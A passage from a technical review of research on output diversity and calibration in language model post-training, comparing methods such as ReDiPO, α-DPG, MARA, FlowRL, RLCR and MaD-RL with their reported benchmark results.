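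This is stronger evidence for changing the pairs than the DivPO results, because the test used a different measure from the one that selected the data. Samuel and colleagues chose both the pairs and the final checkpoints by distance between embeddings, while NoveltyBench uses a separately trained classifier to decide whether two answers are equivalent. The selection also mattered more than further training on the same material, since training on randomly selected pairs from the filtered candidates left Olmo's score at 5.76, almost the same as before.

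The base model's contribution is less certain. Olmo still reached 6.64 without the rewriting step, but Samuel and colleagues did not report a run that used only the instruction-tuned model's responses. One of them checked 30 rewritten responses per model and found that 70% kept the topic at least partly for Qwen, 87% for Llama and 93% for Olmo. Some of the recovered variety may therefore come from the rewriting.

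DivPO failed in these tests but made large gains in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. The results may differ because Samuel and colleagues trained on a wide range of prompts instead of a single task and measured rarity by average probability per token. The labels may also matter, because DivPO normally prefers a response that is both rarer and better, so a model can learn to improve quality and ignore rarity. ReDiPO's labels depend only on variety. DivPO's labels depended only on rarity in the persona task, where it had its clearest success, because all the candidates were valid and had the same reward.

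ReDiPO lowered Qwen's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations from 1 to 10, from 7.45 to 7.04, but changed the other two models' scores little. It also lowered Llama's accuracy on the verifiable instructions of IFEval from 74% to 68%, though DPO and DivPO lowered it further. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell slightly for all three models.

Samuel and colleagues also compared ReDiPO with Chung and colleagues' DDPO, which gives a preference pair more weight in the loss when its preferred response is more unusual. On Qwen, DDPO produced more varied responses, scoring 6.83 on NoveltyBench against 5.88 for ReDiPO on the same prompts. But it scored lower on MT-Bench (5.29 against 7.38), and harmful requests succeeded more often (30% against 8%). DDPO used both human-written training responses and a different loss, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the data from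 those of the loss.

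## Trials of distribution-matching reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new answers throughout training, so designers can train it to match a chosen distribution over answers instead of maximising reward. Most trials of this idea use proofs, mathematics or code, where a program can check the answers and pass@k shows whether extra variety is useful.

### α-DPG on Lean proofs

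Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG, which trains a policy to match the base model's distribution with wrong answers removed. Its parameter α shifts the training objective from forward KL at 0 towards reverse KL at 1. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a seven-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to write Lean proofs. They held out 200 of about 10,000 solvable problems for testing and trained on the rest. Each method ran for 200 steps with 512 sampled proofs per step, and they then sampled 256 proofs of every test problem from each trained model.

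The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 as percentages, and a difference of half a percentage point in pass@256 is one problem. The last column measures the variety of premises, the earlier theorems that a proof relies on. It gives the number of equally common premises that would have the same entropy.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Effective number of premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3 | 86.5 | 63 |
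| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 | 72 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 51 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 48 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 | 40 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 32 |
| GRPO with a rarity reward | 67.7 | 86.0 | 25 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 13 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 13 |

GRPO without a KL penalty raised pass@1 by almost 15 points, but the starting model overtook it at about 16 attempts and solved 11 more problems in 256 attempts. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined, GRPO produced the same proof 16 times. α-DPG with α = 0.25 improved on the starting model in both pass@1 and problems solved in 256 attempts, though its gain in pass@1 was less than half of GRPO's.

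Raising α from 0.25 to 0.9 adds 5 points of pass@1 and reduces the number of problems solved at pass@256 by five. Raising it further to 0.999 adds another 4.7 points but loses nine more problems. At α = 0.999 the variety of premises is also as low as GRPO's, as the theory predicts, since α-DPG becomes ordinary reward maximisation as α approaches 1.

The overall trend is clear, but small differences between settings are not reliable. The model solved 86.0% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts at α = 0.96, 81.5% at 0.97 and 83.5% at 0.98. Some of this variation is sampling luck, because a model with a 1-in-256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 37% chance of failing all 256. Kruszewski and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling the results, which does not capture differences between training runs.

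A policy that matched the filtered base model would solve every problem the base model can ever solve, on every attempt, so the target itself requires no trade-off between precision and coverage. All the policies in the trial were well short of this target, as even the most precise one failed more than a quarter of the time. Policies trained with low values of α produced more wrong proofs, while those trained with high values missed more correct ones. This supports Kruszewski and colleagues' view that the choice of divergence matters for policies that do not reach their target.

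Kruszewski and colleagues also report that α-DPG is unstable when α is about 0.5 or lower unless they cap the pseudo-reward, which they did at 10. The cap limits how strongly training can promote very rare correct proofs, so the runs at low α only approximate forward KL. Estimating the base model's pass rate was less of a problem, because using only the four proofs already sampled for each problem worked about as well as using 128 proofs from the base model.

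### Reward maximisation with a different penalty or reward

GRPO with a strong KL penalty is one of two comparison methods in the Lean trial that cast doubt on whether distribution matching is necessary. It solved 174 problems within 256 attempts at each, against 177 for α-DPG at α = 0.25, and its pass@1 was 1.3 points lower. With β = 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy under that penalty multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, so it is almost identical to α-DPG's target. Much of the difference between α-DPG and Kruszewski and colleagues' default GRPO run may therefore arise because that run had no KL penalty.

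The second is the rarity reward, which He, Fried and Welleck proposed in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025). It ranks the sampled answers by their probability under the current policy and reduces the reward more for more probable answers. The method still maximises reward, yet it matched α-DPG at α = 0.9 on pass@256 and scored slightly higher on pass@1. α-DPG kept more variety among premises, at 32 against 25 for the rarity reward.

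The two runs differed in batch composition as well as objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. The run with the rarity reward used 16 problems per step with 32 proofs each, while α-DPG used 128 problems with four proofs each. The rarity run therefore covered at most 3,200 problems in 200 steps, about a third of the training set. Covering fewer problems probably hurt its results, but larger groups make it easier to tell which correct proofs are rare.

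A reward based on probability can encourage unusual wording as well as unusual ideas. DARLING, from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), rewards differences in meaning instead. As GX-Chen and colleagues describe it, the method measures diversity with a semantic classifier and uses the result to modify the reward. It therefore suits tasks such as story writing, where no checker can compare two answers, but the gain depends on how well the classifier judges what counts as different.

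Other researchers keep the reward and change the penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), for example, uses *f*-divergences other than reverse KL. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes another way to encourage exploration, reviews methods that change, weaken or remove the KL penalty. It reports that these methods can raise pass@k, but that weakening the penalty often makes training unstable and can lower pass@1 or produce policies that exploit flaws in the reward.

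The Lean results therefore give little reason to prefer matching over maximising in itself. A strong penalty or a reward for rarity achieved nearly the same coverage as α-DPG at similar precision. α-DPG's practical advantage is that adjusting one setting covers the whole range of trade-offs between precision and coverage, with results at least as good as those of most alternatives across that range.

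### MARA with a checker and with a reward model

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA, which adds a bonus for rarer good answers, on the task of answering 1 or 2 at random. Ordinary training had collapsed on this task in all but one run. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often, and their answers were valid about as often as with ordinary training.

The bonus and the KL penalty together make this possible. Among good answers, those the policy gives more often get a lower combined score. If the policy answers 1 nine times as often as 2 and β is 0.01, each 2 scores 0.022 more than each 1. The difference is small, but it always favours the less frequent answer. The result held for several values of β, several random seeds and both directions of KL, so it is good evidence that changing the target can prevent collapse. However, the task was easy, with two known answers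 that the starting model could already give.

In the second test, GX-Chen and colleagues used a reward model instead of a checker to score answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on 10,000 English prompts from real chatbot conversations. They set MARA's threshold for good answers at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. They compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The table gives results on NoveltyBench, with ten answers per prompt at temperature 1. The rewards in the table come from a different reward model than the one used in training.

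| Training | Reward | EAD (wording) | Embedding distance (meaning) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA with forward KL had the highest reward, the most varied wording and the most distinct answers. It led GRPO by 0.66 in distinct answers, and each score has a standard error of about 0.25. MARA with reverse KL, which the theory covers most directly, led by only 0.18, well within the noise. Neither version beat GRPO on embedding distance, and all four trained models scored lower on it than the starting model.

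GRPO and RLOO had barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so this was a weak test of whether MARA prevents collapse. ReDiPO, which changes the training pairs for DPO, had a much larger effect on the same benchmark, raising Qwen3-4B's score from 2.56 to 6.00. The starting models differ, but MARA can only rebalance answers that the policy already produces, whereas ReDiPO takes some answers from the base model.

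GX-Chen and colleagues' largest test used models that write molecules as strings of characters, and a program that scored each molecule's promise as a drug. On one task, with 10,000 molecules scored per run, MARA found an average of 6,834 different high-scoring molecules over five random seeds, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, a standard reinforcement learning method. However, MARA's molecules scored lower on a measure of how many structurally distinct groups they formed (59, compared with 67 for REINVENT), though this varied widely between seeds. Giving every string equal probability favours the kinds of molecule that have many variants, just as it favours answers that can be worded in many ways.

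### FlowRL and GFlowRL on mathematics and code

FlowRL applies distribution matching to longer chains of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics, and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on code. They gave FlowRL, PPO and GRPO the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) later simplified the method in *GFlowRL* and trained larger models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, except in the row for problems solved at least once. The mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks.

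| Test | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 32.5 | 32.0 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| Mathematics, 32B | 38.3 | 43.3 | 48.4 | 50.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.8 | 35.1 | 37.4 | 38.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, solved at least once | 52.3 | 54.5 | 56.3 | 58.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 80.1 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 84.9 |

FlowRL had a higher average score than GRPO and PPO in every row of the results table, but it did not lead on every benchmark. At 7 billion parameters, it scored 10 points below GRPO on the AMC 2023 competition problems. At 32 billion, most of its lead over GRPO came from three of the six mathematics benchmarks. On one of these, Minerva, GRPO training lowered the starting model's score from 27% to 19%, so part of FlowRL's lead may reflect a poor GRPO run.

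Average accuracy also doesn't measure variety directly. The LiveCodeBench results are more informative because they also include the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. FlowRL solved 157 of the 279 problems, compared with 152 for PPO. But the gap between this share and average accuracy was 18.8 percentage points for FlowRL, slightly less than PPO's 19.4. FlowRL thus solved more problems because each attempt was more likely to succeed, and there is no sign that its attempts complemented one another better.

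The direct evidence for diversity comes from language models used as judges. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the diversity of solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO. FlowRL solved fewer than a quarter of these problems per attempt at either model size, so most of the solutions the judge compared were wrong. Some of the extra diversity could therefore be among wrong solutions. In one example, GRPO applied the same inequality three times and failed, while FlowRL tried a symmetric case and found the answer. This example shows less repetition within one solution, which is different from diversity across solutions.

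### The difficulty of scaling FlowRL

Liu and colleagues argue that FlowRL is hard to scale because of the small network that predicts its partition function. This network starts from random values and has only a few hundred steps to learn, while the language model is already trained. In one logged FlowRL run, the gradient norm exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps, whereas it stayed below 7 for GRPO and GFlowRL.

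Liu and colleagues then replaced the network's output with random noise. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.2% accuracy in mathematics with noise, slightly above the 35.6% of ordinary FlowRL. This agrees with the theory, in which the partition function does not affect the expected gradient of the loss. At 32 billion parameters, however, noise reduced accuracy from 48.4% to 44.7%. The learned network may have helped the larger model, although a single pair of results is not enough to rule out chance.

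GFlowRL estimates the partition function from the group of answers already sampled for each problem, and it clips the error in its loss to limit the influence of outliers. Without clipping, its 7B mathematics score fell from 40.9% to 37.0%, so clipping accounts for most of its 5.3-point lead over FlowRL. FlowRL also depended on a stabilising step, a correction for samples drawn from an older version of the policy. When Zhu and colleagues removed it, FlowRL's score fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, below GRPO's. Distribution matching alone therefore did not produce the gains in either method.

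The comparison between GFlowRL and the other methods is also uneven. In the table above, Liu and colleagues' scores for GRPO, PPO and FlowRL are the ones Zhu and colleagues had published, but the two groups list different settings. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem in training, and tested at temperature 0.6 with the most probable 95% of tokens. Liu and colleagues list 16 answers per problem in training, and tests at temperature 1 with the most probable 70%. Sampling more answers in training and using a stricter cut-off in testing could each raise accuracy without any change in the objective.

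Liu and colleagues tested scaling more directly on two larger mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. FlowRL did not converge on either. On the model with 30 billion parameters, GFlowRL reached 78.3% in mathematics, compared with 75.8% for GRPO and 74.5% before training. On the model with 235 billion, GFlowRL reached 83.4% after only 30 training steps, compared with 82.4% for GRPO after 100 steps and 81.3% before training. Distribution matching can therefore work at this scale, with a modest gain in accuracy, but these figures do not show whether it also preserves more variety.

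Liu and colleagues used another model judge to score diversity on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaged over five runs, PPO scored 1.15, GRPO 1.21, FlowRL 2.64 and GFlowRL 3.93. They report a variance of about 0.53, or a standard deviation of 0.73. Noise of that size can't explain the gap between GFlowRL and GRPO, though the scores depend on how one model rates diversity.

They also compared GFlowRL with DeepCoder, which its developers trained from the same 14-billion-parameter model using an improved version of GRPO. Given 16 attempts at each of 408 competitive programming problems, GFlowRL solved 108 that DeepCoder did not, while DeepCoder solved two that GFlowRL did not. Part of this gap may come from unfinished answers, because DeepCoder produced no executable program in at least one of the examples that Liu and colleagues print. If both models had finished their answers, the gap would be strong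 evidence that GFlowRL has wider coverage.

### From checkable answers to human preferences

These results carry over only partly to human preferences. In theorem proving, wide coverage does the user little harm because Lean discards the failed proofs, which made up 38% of α-DPG's output at α = 0.25. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually gets one answer and has no checker, so a similar rate of poor answers would be a serious problem. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that weaker adherence to constraints could be more worrying when the aim is to align a model with particular policies or behaviours.

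The filtered target also requires dividing answers into correct and incorrect, which on a contested question means taking a side. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer, 20% prefer another, and the reference model gives both equally often. With β = 0.1, the effect of MARA depends on the threshold. If both answers count as good, each gets half of the probability. If only the majority's answer counts as good, the minority's answer gets about one millionth of the probability, the same as under ordinary RLHF. Neither result matches the 80% to 20% split, and a small change in the threshold can switch the policy from one to the other.

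Graded rewards cause a further problem for the flow-based methods. Like FlowRL, GFlowRL divides log-probabilities by answer length, and Liu and colleagues show that, for answers of equal length, this is equivalent to multiplying β by that length. Their β multiplies the reward, so a higher value makes the target narrower. With their default β of 8 and answers of 1,000 tokens, the target is as narrow as that of RLHF with a KL coefficient of 0.000125. This does no harm when every correct answer has a reward of exactly 1. With a learned reward model, however, scoring just 0.001 higher than another answer would multiply an answer's probability relative to the other by about 3,000, so matching this target perfectly would itself cause mode collapse.

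## Evidence on calibration

The two kinds of calibration, accurate confidence and correct sampling frequencies, need separate tests because training can improve one and leave the other poor.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It has a confidence of 90% on five of them and 60% on the other five, and it gets three right in each group. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

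$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\big|$$

The gap is 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.15. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here it is

$$\frac{3(0.1)^2 + 2(0.9)^2 + 3(0.4)^2 + 2(0.6)^2}{10} = 0.285$$

Lower values are better for both ECE and the Brier score. A model that gets six of ten questions right and has 60% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone find the four errors. Its Brier score would be 0.24. Only a model with full confidence in its right answers and none in its wrong ones gets a Brier score of zero. A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, which is 0.5 if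 confidence is assigned at random.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways. On multiple-choice questions, they usually take the model's probabilities for the letters A to D and rescale them to sum to one. They can also ask the model for a percentage, or work out how its probability divides among answers with different meanings. The last method links calibration to output diversity. A model that gives the same answer in every sample has 100% confidence by this measure, so it is calibrated only if it is always right.

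### Calibration after RLHF and DPO

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) includes an early test of RLHF models, which looked very miscalibrated. A sampling temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several different tasks. At that temperature, a 99% confidence in one of two options becomes 86%. Since one setting worked for all the tasks, RLHF had probably exaggerated the models' confidence without erasing what they knew about which answers were likely. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature cannot undo. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 also found worse calibration after RLHF, according to *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025).

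The theory predicts overconfidence, because the optimal policy of RLHF and DPO raises people's preferences to a high power. Slocum and colleagues therefore expected Soft Preference Learning, which gives entropy its own weight, to improve calibration. They trained Mistral-7B models as in their mathematics trial and tested them on TruthfulQA and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They measured confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the four answer letters.

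The charts show that ordinary DPO made the model clearly less calibrated than after SFT. Raising the entropy weight α relative to β reduced the calibration error, which soon fell below the SFT model's. Accuracy stayed about the same, and α/β ratios slightly above 1 gave both higher accuracy and lower calibration error than DPO.

The method's advantage comes from acting on whole responses and almost disappears when the answer is one letter, so this result does not show that the new loss is better than a higher temperature. Slocum and colleagues say that ordinary temperature scaling works well on multiple-choice questions.

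*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures confidence over meanings instead of letters. It compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained with SFT, and one trained with SFT and then DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper proposes that this is because pretraining and SFT use a proper loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, while DPO does not use a proper loss for the model's answers.

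These two experiments are the most direct evidence that preference training harms calibration more than SFT does, but they are not independent. Slocum and colleagues followed the recipe behind the second study's DPO model, with a different β, so both results concern the same small model and the same set of preferences.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data from seven tasks, including trivia, common sense and school mathematics. For open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

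| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

In Xie, Liu and Yao's experiment, SFT gave by far the best calibration. They also conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but ECE fell slightly under both and only DPO lowered AUROC. They attribute the falls in ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays too high. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows how well each method repairs an overconfident model, not how much each would harm a calibrated one. The training data also included the question about whether an answer was correct, so SFT directly taught the model to give the confidence that the test measured.

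The repair let a developer choose how cautious the system should be. On trivia questions, Xie, Liu and Yao had the model look up documents only when its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the starting model's look-up rate only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change raised the rate from 2% to 84%.

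### Repairs after preference training

Temperature scaling fits one temperature on labelled questions after training. Xiao, Hou and colleagues compared it with further SFT on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The table gives ECE for three models trained with DPO, on questions similar to those used for recalibration and on science questions from a different dataset.

| Model | Test questions | After DPO | Temperature scaling | Further SFT |
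|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | Similar | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| | Different | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Olmo 2-7B | Similar | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| | Different | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B | Similar | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| | Different | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Both repairs worked on similar questions, but the temperature transferred poorly to different questions for two of the three models. The further SFT did not reduce accuracy and hardly changed how often the models favoured the response that people preferred. Much of the miscalibration is therefore reversible. The starting values are not typical, however, because Xiao, Hou and colleagues chose these models for their poor calibration and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B model, whose calibration was decent in their tests.

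SFT can also make a model overconfident. When Xiao, Hou and colleagues trained on the text of the questions as well as the answers, accuracy reached 90% but calibration was poor. They had to add a penalty for calibration error, which gave Tulu 83% accuracy and an ECE of 0.09. A proper loss encourages calibration on the training data but does not guarantee it on new questions.

Other researchers have tried to make the temperature more flexible. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token, and reports 10% to 50% better calibration than earlier methods on three benchmarks. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retrains the model instead. Its method gives each token in the vocabulary its own temperature and offset, and adjusts these to raise the entropy of predictions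 on held-out questions while training the model to fit the correct answers. The paper reports the clearest gains on types of question that were not in the training data.

Raising entropy improves calibration only because these models are overconfident. A maximum-entropy model would give every option the same probability, which is far too little confidence for a model that is usually right. Jin and colleagues rely on fitting the model to correct answers to keep entropy from rising too far.

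Adjusting the temperature also does not change how a model expresses confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models still preferred emphatic expressions to hedged ones at the highest temperature. The reward may be part of the cause. An open reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, emphatic ones 0.8 and hedged ones −1.9, so a policy trained on these scores would learn not to hedge. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also identifies reward models as a possible cause of overconfidence and proposes calibrating them before or during RLHF.

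Confidence that a model states as a number can be just as unreliable. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.33 for GPT-5-mini on a humour dataset and 0.62 on one about emotion. A correction fitted to labelled examples reduced these to 0.03 and 0.01. On the humour dataset, though, the Brier score fell only from 0.34 to 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from a constant confidence of 50%, so the corrected confidence was still little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Without an SFT version of GPT-5-mini for comparison, these figures do not show which stage of training caused the miscalibration.

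### Rewards for accurate confidence

The main counter-example to the idea that maximising reward makes models overconfident comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), trains a model to reason, answer and then state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

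$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

which is the usual reward for correctness minus the Brier score. For an answer with a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The slope of this expression with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the best stated confidence is *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct, so giving up accuracy for better calibration never increases it. An answer that is right 80% of the time has an expected reward of 0.64 with a stated confidence of 80%, but 0.60 with a stated confidence of 100%.

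Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn a perfect score. The Brier term is also safer than the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. With the logarithmic score, an answer with an even chance of being correct would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the zero for an answer that is certainly wrong.

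Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions were hard to answer with certainty. The table compares RLCR with training that rewards only correctness. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

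| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR removed almost all the calibration error on HotpotQA with hardly any loss of accuracy. On other datasets it halved the base model's error to 0.21, which is still high. Results were similar after training on mathematics. On mathematics problems, RLCR had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward and 0.39 for the base model.

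Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse only on the other datasets. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the correctness reward improved the answers while stated confidence stayed near its maximum. A model that always states 100% confidence and is right 63% of the time has an ECE of exactly 0.37, and the same calculation gives 0.46 on the other datasets. The trained model's AUROC was 0.50, the value for guessing, so its stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

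The improvement under RLCR came mainly from the reward, not from the instruction to think about uncertainty. Damani and colleagues gave the ordinary model the same instruction, and its ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip its uncertainty analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09.

Maximising reward therefore causes overconfidence when the reward ignores confidence or favours confident answers, but it does not have to. Rewarding accurate confidence, however, does not reward variety. Suppose answer A is correct with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2. Under RLCR's reward, a policy that always gives A with 80% confidence gets an average reward of 0.64. A policy that gives B in a fifth of its samples, with 20% confidence, and A in the rest gets only 0.52. The optimal policy is thus perfectly calibrated but always gives the same answer, which suits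 someone who reads one reply but doesn't help someone who wants alternatives.

### Matching a required mix of answers

In other tasks, how often each output is sampled matters. A developer who generates training data, for example, may want equal numbers of solutions in several programming languages. A well-calibrated statement of the probabilities does not help if the samples come out in the wrong proportions.

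*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), a method from Meta, changes the reward to depend on a group of samples. It sorts the samples for each prompt into categories, calculates each category's share π, and gives each sample a reward based on the gap between its category's π and the target share *p*. The reward formula depends on which divergence the designer wants to reduce. The table shows the rewards for a category with a 20% target in a group of 16.

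| Divergence | Reward | If 1 of 16 samples is in the category | If 8 of 16 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | *p* − π | 0.14 | −0.30 |
| Forward KL | *p*/π − 1 | 2.20 | −0.60 |
| Reverse KL | log(*p*/π) | 1.16 | −0.92 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ log((*p* + π)/2π) | 0.37 | −0.18 |

All four rewards encourage rare categories and discourage common ones, but the forward KL reward gives by far the largest bonus to rare ones. It is the DPG pseudo-reward applied to categories instead of whole texts. When every category has the same target, the squared-distance reward matches GAPO, an earlier method for making outputs more varied.

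Kulkarni and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using two sets of mathematics problems and one of competitive programming problems. The categories were five natural languages for mathematics and five programming languages for code. Without further training, the model wrote nearly all its solutions in English or Python, so they first used SFT to make the five languages for each task about equally common. They then trained the model with GRPO, either on correctness alone or on correctness combined with matching a target distribution over languages. One target gave each language a fifth of the answers. The other excluded two languages (English and Chinese for mathematics, Python and C++ for code) and divided the answers equally among the remaining three. None of the test prompts mentioned a language.

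When trained on correctness alone, the model lost its balance between languages and drifted towards Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on MATH and Python on the programming problems. With an equal mix as the target, every MaD-RL run ended closer to balance than any run trained on correctness alone. For all four rewards, the median Jensen-Shannon divergence from the equal mix was below 0.005 on GSM8K and 0.008 on MATH, compared with 0.42 for a model that uses only one language.

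The target with excluded languages was harder and revealed clearer differences between the rewards. The table shows the divergence from that target for the best and worst of the four rewards, and the loss of accuracy for both targets.

| Problems | Divergence, reverse KL | Divergence, squared distance | Pass@1, correctness only | Pass@1, MaD-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.006 | 0.022 | 86.7% | 80.2% to 84.0% |
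| MATH | 0.007 | 0.029 | 46.7% | 38.1% to 45.4% |
| CodeContests | 0.006 | 0.095 | 37.9% | 31.7% to 35.2% |

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the target requires languages in which the model is weaker. After the initial SFT, the model solved 47% of the programming problems it attempted in C++ and 15% of those it attempted in Go. Kulkarni and colleagues could not separate the effect of using weaker languages from changes in skill within each language, because each model chose the language for each problem.

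The success of reverse KL here supports GX-Chen and colleagues' argument that it does not cause collapse when the model can match the target, as it easily can with five categories. Forward KL did best in a simpler test without a correctness reward, in which the model had to name one of five valid options, such as one of the five oceans. It is unclear from these experiments why the ranking changed.

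MaD-RL can still lose a category. In some runs, a language that should have been common fell below 2% of answers. When every sample in a group uses the same language, all of them receive the same matching reward, which GRPO cancels by subtracting the group average. The method also controls only the property that the designer specifies, so one proof written in five languages would perfectly match a target of equal shares for each language.

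### Sampling from a stated distribution

A model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to toss a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 68%. For five of the six distribution families they tested, it correctly named the family and its parameters at least 90% of the time, but its samples were far from the target. The optimal RLCR policy also makes accurate statements, but its samples never vary.

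They also use GRPO with a reward for each sample, because a single score for the whole group would cancel out. Their reward, called the witness advantage, is

$$A_i = 2\big(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

where *q* is the target probability of outcome *xᵢ* and *p̂*₋ᵢ is its share among the other samples in the group. If an outcome should appear 30% of the time and makes up 50% of the other samples, the reward is −0.4. Apart from the factor of 2, this is MaD-RL's squared-distance reward with the sample itself left out of the count. Leaving it out matters because a sample that counts itself adds a slight push towards fewer outcomes.

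Arabi and colleagues trained a model on 80 distributions, such as biased coins and Poisson counts, then tested it on 100 distributions from five new families. They measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. They then subtracted the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance, so a score of zero matches a perfect sampler. The table also gives scores on MMLU and on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

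| Method | Excess distance | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Asking the model to write out probabilities | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| SFT on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Choosing the best temperature for each target removed only 19% of the error. No temperature can change which outcome is the most probable.

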